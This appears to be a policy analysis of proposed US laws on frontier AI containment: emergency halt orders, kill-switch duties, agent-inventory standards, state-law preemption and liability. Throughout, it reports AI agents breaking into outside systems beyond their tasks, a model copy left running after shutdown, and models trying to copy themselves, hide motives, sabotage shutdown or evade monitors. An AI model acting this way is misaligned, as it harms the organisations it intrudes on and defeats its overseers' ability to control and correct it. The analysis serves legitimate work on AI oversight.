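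A provisional order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until a final order is issued, courts may hear only constitutional claims.

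An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the order excludes them, later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. Developers can miss copies when they shut a model down. OpenAI found a copy of its research model still running six days after it thought it had shut down the whole model family.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act when the chance exists now, even if the disaster is not close. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

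The penalties depend on the duty:

- Breaking a framework, audit, reporting or verification duty would cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.
- A large developer that ran a frontier model without registering would pay $10,000 a day.
- Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

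SB 53 leaves unclear what counts as one violation. Counting by the day resolves part of that uncertainty, but not how to count many agents that break the same rule on the same day. State attorneys general who opt in could sue for the $1 million penalties if the federal government did not, but they could not issue an emergency order.

No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless Congress coordinated the two bills, this clause might therefore conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives the Homeland Security secretary a similar power.

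### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft, the AEGIS Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require developers to test their models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Draft AEGIS Act |
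|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Licensed after a review of their methods | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Report of imminent danger | Within 72 hours of the verifier's determination | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| Harm threshold for a halt | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who can order a halt | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
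| Other federal agencies | Barred from acting on the same ground | Barred from suspending a model |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection |
| State laws overridden | Risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | The same three areas |

The harm threshold in Anthropic's draft applies to a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft's 72-hour deadline could allow more delay, because an evaluator that found a danger halfway through an assessment might not have to report it until the assessment was complete.

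Anthropic's approach to coverage is broader in one respect, because it would include companies that spend heavily on AI research but have no revenue. King wants the same change in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft builds on its June policy framework, which, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

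The requirement for a judge protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic has reason to want that protection. The Trump administration barred the company from the Pentagon in February and, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could stop a company's work for weeks before a court reviewed the evidence.

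Going to court would probably add less delay than it seems. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Gathering the evidence would usually take longer, and the Secretary would need evidence under the FRONTIER Act too. Still, a judge could refuse the request, and the extra step could matter in an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face, where the agents gained broad access in under 13 hours.

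Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. He had earlier called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced, according to King.

Disagreements with Anthropic may also have put an earlier bill on hold in July, when Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to agreement on it. This comes from Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, a second-hand account of anonymous sources quoted by Punchbowl, a political news outlet.

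### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the blueprint's most important requirements as tests for severe risks, transparency reports that can be compared across companies, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make compliance a condition for selling to the government. On 9 September, after the breach, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

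The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint lists duties that can only be met in sequence. Audits of different companies can't be compared without methods for measuring severe risks, and many of those methods do not yet exist. A law that made the duties binding at once could therefore produce reports that nobody could compare.

### Can anyone carry out the audits?

The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, but its drafters partly anticipated it. They left the choice of methods to the verifiers, who must explain how they will keep up with new technology and can lose their licences if their methods become obsolete. King thinks this flexibility is the bill's greatest strength, because technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date.

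Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. If methods for measuring catastrophic risk are as immature as the institute believes, an honest official might be unable to make that finding about any applicant. The duty to hire a verifier would then never begin, because it starts a year after the first verifier with room for a client is licensed. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence as soon as the rules were due, very large developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire a verifier.

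Containment may be easier to check than catastrophic risk as a whole. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring during their pilot review without needing an agreed way to measure the probability of a disaster. The Under Secretary could begin by requiring such checks while researchers develop better measures of severe risk.

Government capacity is a harder problem, because one new office would have to finish three sets of rules in 180 days, license verifiers, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. The bill gives the office only registration fees, which are meant to cover just the cost of registration. The June draft, by contrast, would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion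 Draft* (2026).

Supporters can reply that private verifiers would do most of the checking, and that only a few developers are large enough to need them. But the government would still have to tell good verifiers from poor ones, and US meat inspectors could not make a similar judgement about safety plans. King wants Congress to fund the existing centre so that it can supply shared testing methods. Without that money, the Under Secretary would depend heavily on the verifiers' own account of what works.

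### Are the harm thresholds too high?

Baker Botts and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* both point out that none of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 caused mass deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Critics could conclude that neither the Secretary nor a judge could have stopped any of the escapes.

The thresholds, however, describe harm that might happen, not harm already done. After agents had gained administrator access at a major software platform, the Secretary could have argued that a much worse attack was foreseeable. That argument would probably have been harder to make about the Medicare portal, where an agent opened files of general data. It would also be harder to make under Anthropic's draft, because a judge would have to accept that the danger was imminent.

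A high threshold makes sense for an order that can shut down a company's research, but the FRONTIER Act gives officials few powers below it. After a smaller escape, the Under Secretary could demand a new assessment of a very large developer, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the company's framework. Neither could simply order the company to repair its sandbox. The threshold matters less for incident reports, because "loss of control" has no minimum harm. The value of those reports, however, depends on how officials and courts interpret the term.

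### The override of state laws

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. But "new" could suggest that older laws survive, and King describes the override as applying to new state laws, so a court might have to decide whether older laws are covered.

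States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchases. California's attorney general could still pursue OpenAI under general law. SB 813 might also survive, because it creates a status for verifiers without requiring any developer to hire one.

The bill sets no delay for the override, although large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the override reaches existing laws, the federal duties might not replace SB 53 until months after California lost the power to enforce it. Congress could fix this by starting the override when the federal duties begin.

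#### The argument for one national rule

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that differing state rules are costly and confusing, and that a federal law helps only if it replaces them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

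The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate in December that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These concerns are reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier safety laws, which cover only a few very large companies and closely resemble one another.

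#### The argument for state authority

King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the override in the June draft. That override would have blocked state laws on how companies develop models and expired after three years. At the December debate, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still criticizing the three-year period, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer laws, but his objection applies more strongly to it because its override has no expiry date.

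Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same audience that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. The National Governors Association took a middle position in November. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the governors would leave national and international risks to the federal government, while states would continue to govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee. That division could allow a federal containment law.

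Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law" and that any override should be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's October draft is consistent with that position only if the draft counts as a strong federal law.

#### Trahan's revision

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rule, leaving more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

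Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. California's SB 53 could be hard to judge because its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but its protection for whistleblowers is stronger. A court comparing whole statutes would have to weigh the weaker deadline against the stronger protection. Comparing them clause by clause would be easier, and would let California keep its whistleblower rules while companies followed the faster federal deadline.

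A federal floor wouldn't give industry a single set of rules, because any state could still add stricter ones. But it is probably the safer choice for containment, because the technology changes quickly and states could correct a weak federal standard without waiting for Congress to act again.

### The prospects in December 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan was rewriting it, and Obernolte had not accepted her changes. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January will need to be reintroduced.

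Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so they will need some Republicans there. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate.

President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, although he signed the voluntary Accord in September. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A full override of state laws might therefore have been the FRONTIER Act's main appeal to him. Trahan's revision makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but removes much of that appeal.

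Democrats also disagree among themselves about where to start. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu is promoting the AI Kill Switch Act instead. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell has written a separate framework that would require developers to report losing control of autonomous agents. This requirement fits the events of 2026 more closely than the wording of the FRONTIER Act does.

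On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill, whether to override state laws, or whether the Senate should have a new committee for AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions. Even so, Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP she was more hopeful than a year earlier, partly because new state laws were putting pressure on Congress to act.

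## Bills that require specific controls: the AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), US House bill H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House the same day, does not require developers to be able to stop their agents.

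The bill's text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anadolu calls that disclosure the bill's immediate catalyst. It may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill, but probably not how they worded it. This helps explain why the bill may not cover an attack that began inside a test.

### Which systems and companies the bill covers

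The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system (or a product that incorporates one), offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

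Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that the bill goes further than state laws because it also covers companies that build their own systems on a frontier model. She expects the revenue test to exclude businesses that only use such a system.

The revenue test may not cover new models. If "such technology" means one particular system, the duty would not apply to a model until the year after it first earned $500 million. Developers replace their models so often that some models might never meet the test. A court could avoid this result by counting revenue from all of a company's covered systems together.

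It is also unclear whether the bill covers internal use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties. The bill's text, however, uses the offer to third parties to define a covered company, not a covered system. Once a company qualifies through a commercial product, its duty to maintain a way to stop its systems could extend to its large research models. Companies would probably argue for the narrower reading, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

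As computing gets cheaper, $100 million would also buy more of it, so a model covered today might fall below the cost threshold if a company trained it again in three years. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would write the rules, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It could broaden or narrow them, which avoids the one-way threshold that King criticises in the FRONTIER Act.

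### What a company must be able to do

The bill names eight kinds of action. CISA would have to require the ability to carry out four of them and would only have to consider the other four.

| Action | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference (running the model to produce output) | Required | The model produces nothing for anyone |
| End user access | Required | Customers lose the system, though the company could still run it |
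| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Required | Other customers keep the system |
| Shut down the system | Required | The whole system goes out of service |
| Limit speed, user access or computing power | To be considered | The system does less in a given time, which gives people longer to react |
| Disable or restrict a capability | To be considered | An agent might lose its web access but still answer questions |
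| Suspend the system | To be considered | The system goes out of service for a time |
| Switch to a backup or an earlier version | To be considered | Services that depend on the system can continue |

Anadolu's summary, like several others, lists reducing computing power and disabling capabilities among the requirements. These partial controls matter because an order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and a company can't make a small correction if it can only shut the system down.

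In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The bill would require developers to be able to suspend single accounts, but that ability would not have helped, because Anthropic did not know which accounts belonged to foreign nationals.

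### When the government could give an order

Homeland Security could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event qualify, all of them only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults):

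- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

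The harm thresholds are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's 50 deaths or $1 billion, but here the harm must already have happened. The other three triggers have no minimum harm. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, Anthropic reported in October that a Claude agent had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during internal testing. If a customer's agent did the same while running an errand, that could count as loss of control. Any order would have to be mild, but the company would have to report the incident to the government. CISA might receive more reports than it could read under a definition this broad, given how many organisations OpenAI alone had to notify by late October.

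The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and presents the bill as an answer to the awkward use of export law against Anthropic in June. Commerce acted then because researchers at Amazon had found a way around one model's safeguards. Getting around safeguards does not make a model conceal anything or pursue a goal of its own, so it seems Homeland Security would have had no incident on which to base an order under the bill unless severe damage had followed.

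If CISA adopted the bill's graduated measures, a company would need controls that apply earlier, when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. But the company would decide when to use those controls, because the government could not issue an order until an incident had occurred.

### Reports, records and appeals

A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it to Homeland Security. SB 53 has the same deadline. The reports would be exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws. The bill would not require a company to notify any organisation whose systems its agent had entered.

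After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation. It would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Homeland Security would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic check. This provision is strong because the government would not have to take the company's word that a model was off. The duty to preserve records is weaker because it begins only with the order. A company could discover an incident, take 15 days to report it and lose the relevant logs in the meantime without violating that duty. The bill also does not specify how long a company must keep what it preserves.

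The company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

The bill would let companies go to court earlier than the FRONTIER Act would, but it would protect them less against a long shutdown because its orders would have no expiry date.

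### Whether the fines would deter a large developer

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general duties and up to $20 million a day for violating its provisions on emergency orders. Homeland Security would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The table compares the maximum fines with a company's average daily revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Revenue per day | $2 million fine as a share | $20 million fine as a share |
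|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the bill's minimum) | $1.4 million | 146% | About 15 times |
| $5 billion (the revenue test for the FRONTIER Act's top tier) | $13.7 million | 15% | 146% |
| $70 billion (unconfirmed figure for OpenAI) | $192 million | 1% | 10% |

The last row uses a September Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $2 million in about 15 minutes and $20 million in two and a half hours.

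The smaller fine may still work, because the company would weigh it against the cost of building a shutdown mechanism. Bhargava expects building one to be costly and burdensome, but a fine of $2 million a day adds up to $730 million a year, and a working mechanism probably costs far less.

A company under an emergency order would weigh the fine against the income it would lose by obeying. If the model brought in more than a tenth of that $192 million a day, the $20 million fine would be less than the lost revenue. The true comparison is with lost profit, which is smaller, and a company that defied the government in an emergency would also lose customers. Because the fine alone might still not be enough, the bill also lets Homeland Security refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to compel the company to obey. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine for defying an order is half as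 large, but executives might fear its prison sentences more than a fine on the company.

A separate clause weakens the incentive to keep the shutdown switch working. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If Homeland Security ordered a shutdown and the switch failed because of an unnoticed software fault, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch without penalty. The clause is sensible for late paperwork, but it should not apply to a failed emergency shutdown.

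### What a shutdown ability can and cannot do

Stopping an agent works best when its model runs only on the developer's machines. The agent needs new output from the model to plan each step, so once the developer cuts off that output, the agent cannot decide what to do next, even if it is working inside someone else's network.

#### Copies and programs left running

Shutting down a model at its developer does not stop a copy running elsewhere. Semafor notes that a capable model may know that people could switch it off, and that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, one of the bill's supporters, cites similar behaviour in controlled tests. This evidence does not show that a model has established itself outside its developer's control, but it is a reason to put the shutdown control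 where the model cannot alter it.

Background jobs and logins can also stay active after the model is shut down. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that uses a model to operate autonomously, so an order to shut down a system could cover the agent software on the developer's own machines. But none of the four required abilities would stop a script on somebody else's server or cancel a stolen password.

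#### Released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and run, and the developers cannot recall those copies. The bill as written would not affect these open-weight models, according to an article on Ted Lieu's office website. Lieu calls them "a difficult problem" because a company can't repair a model that is already on other people's machines. He has not ruled out including open-weight models in an alert system later.

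CISA would have to consider how companies make their weights available when it updated the definitions, so it might add some of these models by rule. That would do little about copies already in circulation. A rule could still apply to a developer that also sells access to its open-weight model on its own servers, but that would stop only the version on those servers.

#### Services that depend on the model

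Stopping a model also stops the work that relies on it. Companies use language models to detect attacks, as Hugging Face did in July, so a shutdown could disable defenders' tools during an incident. CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and switching to an earlier version could keep services running. But the earlier version is safer only if it lacks the fault that caused the incident, and two versions trained on the same faulty tasks might share it.

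The bill would also have effects outside the United States. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that foreign governments are increasingly uneasy about Washington's control over models used around the world. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. The bill would require companies to notify foreign users as they would any others, where practicable, but Homeland Security would not have to consult those users' governments.

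#### A stop that nobody tests or uses in time

The bill would require companies to maintain a mechanism for stopping their AI systems but would not itself require them to test it, although OpenAI's automated stop mechanism reportedly failed on 20 September. CISA could add a testing requirement by rule. It would have 90 days after enactment to issue the binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

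A kill switch also depends on someone noticing that it is needed. Bill Gates told Politico that a kill switch is "not enough" and urged the industry to rely on continuous automated monitoring, FOX 13 Seattle reports. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed kill switches under human control. The two measures are compatible, but the bill covers only kill switches. A company with a perfect kill switch and no monitoring could comply with the bill and still learn of an escape only when the victim reported it. An attack like July's would be over by the time the company reported the incident and Homeland Security consulted two other agencies, so an order would probably be more useful for preventing a repeat than for ending the attack.

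### The supporters' case, and who should hold the switch

Supporters can accept most of these limits and still favour the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no existing law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. A shutdown mechanism that works for most incidents is better than none, and a company can't wait for an emergency to build one. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group concerned about human extinction, calls the bill a step in the right direction but says more work is needed.

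Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares a stop to the brakes that let a car go fast. He argues that developers with reliable controls will release products sooner and win customers in higher-stakes markets. There is some evidence for this. Bhargava reports that companies already ask AI suppliers for something like a kill switch in their contracts, and OpenAI built Control Room though no law required it. But these examples also suggest that the market may produce stops without a law. The better reason for a law is that customers pay for control over the products they use but have little reason to pay for control over a research model that might harm someone else.

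Lieu says the bill is targeted and would not dictate how anyone builds a model. In October Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, agreed that developers should have a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Both men opposed slowing AI development. A kill switch is one of the few controls that members on both sides can support without first agreeing on whether to slow development. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down, though this is weak evidence that voters would accept the disruption of an actual shutdown.

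There is more disagreement about who should decide to use the kill switch. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a competing bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, that would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it by objecting, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools for analysing prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

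Paul's objection is weaker against Lieu's bill because its cost and revenue thresholds exclude most medical software companies. Kennedy's concern applies more directly, because an official could misjudge an incident or use the power to pressure a company. Under Lieu's bill, however, the company would still operate the switch, and the government would have no direct access to its servers. A company that has a switch may still prefer not to use it, as when OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alarm of 27 June. Lieu's bill addresses this risk by letting the government order a stop, while Kennedy's version does not.

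In late November, Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wanted a vote before the new Congress began in January. Lau and colleagues report that Moran became a co-chair of a new cross-party AI safety caucus. The bill therefore has well-placed sponsors in both parties, even if they have to reintroduce it in January. It does not override state law, so it avoids the dispute that has held up the FRONTIER Act.

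### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Kill Switch Act concerns the company that supplies a model. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, concerns organisations whose networks agents operate on. These organisations may not know how many agents they have, because employees can start them and outside software can include them. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) gives 3 September as the date the Stop Rogue AI Act was introduced, but *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026) gives 9 September.

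The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, one year to produce standards and guidelines for agents. They would explain how an organisation can:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems, in a form that software can read;
- verify who built and operates each agent, without relying on the supplier's word;
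- monitor agents in real time, including for data theft and for actions outside their approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

Sabin adds that the standards should cover tests of an agent's security and reliability, and unalterable logs of its actions. These items match the parts of a containment framework more closely than the Kill Switch Act does. An "approved limit" means the same as an authorised scope, and revoking an agent's access also cuts off logins that would otherwise remain valid after the model stops. A developer could apply the same standards to the agents it runs in its own research.

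Gottheimer compares the idea to a licence plate, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). It would help most with tracing. With a verifiable identity, the registry in May's RubyGems attack might have known whom to call. But an agent that breaks into a network is unlikely to identify itself, so the identity would have to come from equipment the agent can't control, such as a gateway that marks all traffic leaving the developer's network. Traffic that left by another route would be unmarked. An inventory has a similar limit, because it can help an organisation recognise an unlisted program as an intruder only if the organisation can detect the program.

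#### Who would have to follow the standards

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, and NIST and CISA would add them to existing federal cybersecurity guidance. Contractors bidding for new federal work would face pressure to meet the standards, which would give developers that sell to the government a commercial reason to comply. However, the sponsors describe no fine for private companies that don't.

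Setting the standards through government contracts makes them easier to introduce and change, because the government can revise contract terms without a new statute. But the bill would have little effect on research, because a contract for a coding agent usually covers the product the agency buys, not the supplier's experiments with other models.

The bill's backers include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which all sell security or internet services. Infoblox's business is built on the domain name system, the internet's address book, and it praised the bill for promoting discovery standards that use that system. These commercial interests don't make the approach wrong, but NIST would need to check that its standards describe what an organisation must achieve and do not favour one supplier's product.

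#### Standards that already exist

NIST had begun work on agents before the bill. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and research on agent security and identity. The bill would therefore mainly add a deadline, a list of required subjects and a link to federal purchasing.

The Singapore government's earlier Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it, and decide when a person must approve an action. It also recommends training for users and technical controls throughout the agent's life.

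The American bill starts with finding agents that are already on a network, while Singapore's framework starts with deciding what an agent may do. Both steps are necessary, but deciding what an agent may do has to come first, because a monitor can't detect an agent "outside its approved limits" until someone has approved those limits.

### Which controls belong in a statute

Lawler argues that a pause in AI development would neither create a kill switch nor produce an inventory of the agents in a hospital's network. He is right that someone has to build these controls, and a statute can ensure that someone does. Coglianese and Crum accept narrow prescriptions for obvious good practices, and the ability to stop a system is one. Developers will still need that ability after the technology changes, and an inspector can test it. The same is true of the ability to revoke an agent's credentials.

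The bills' details become outdated faster. The Kill Switch Act describes companies that offer a model through a hosted service, which is how most frontier developers sell their models now, and sets a dollar threshold whose meaning changes with the price of computing. CISA could correct both in its yearly rules if it has the staff to keep them current. NIST's one-year deadline is harder to reconcile with the pace of development. OpenAI shelved Astra's planned successor less than two months after warning about Astra, so a standard that named particular tools could be obsolete by the time it appeared.

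The statute should therefore require a result and leave the method to rules that an agency can revise. The Kill Switch Act mostly does this, but it leaves out what an inspector could measure. It sets no time limit for a stop to work, though it requires a company to preserve records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable" after an order. OpenAI reports 35 seconds for Control Room, which suggests that a limit of a few minutes would be realistic for a company that runs its models centrally. CISA could set that limit by rule, require each company to meet it in regular drills, and lower it as the technology improves.

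## Liability and a duty of care

A legislature can let developers choose their own controls and make them liable either for any escape or only for escapes that their carelessness allowed. After an escape, courts decide what the developer owes. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents.

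### What existing US law covers

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so many victims would sue for negligence under state law. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, an account of a congressional discussion in October, lists the four elements a plaintiff generally has to prove:

- the company had a duty of care;
- it failed to take reasonable precautions;
- the victim suffered an injury that the law recognises;
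- the failure caused the injury.

Victims of an escape may have trouble meeting the third element, because many states limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. If an agent enters a company's servers, the company may spend a great deal on investigators and new passwords even though nothing is physically broken.

Product liability is another possible claim, if an AI system counts as a product and is defective or lacks adequate warnings. Dickinson Wright reports that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. But courts developed product liability for things that companies sell or distribute, so it fits a research prototype badly. Negligence fits better because it concerns the company's conduct.

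A company probably can't avoid either claim by blaming the agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer.

California's AB 316 makes this an explicit rule by barring the defence that the AI acted autonomously. The victim must still prove their case, and a developer could still argue that its precautions were reasonable or that nobody could have foreseen the route the agent took.

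#### Why hacking law fits badly

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets a victim sue over a loss of at least $5,000. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards the $5,000, which helps victims who have only financial losses.

The difficulty is proving the developer's intent. In METR's transcripts, agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but an agent's written reasoning is not evidence of what its developer intended. The developer may have set the task without knowing about the break-in. A prosecutor can point to a human decision if a manager learns that agents are inside another company's servers and lets them continue. A law that requires actual knowledge therefore gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents too closely.

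Two suits against OpenAI take different approaches to this problem. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is suing under California's hacking law, which Dickinson Wright says also generally requires knowing or intentional conduct. In its defence, OpenAI points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model. It took these steps after the July breach, so they are weak evidence of the care it took beforehand.

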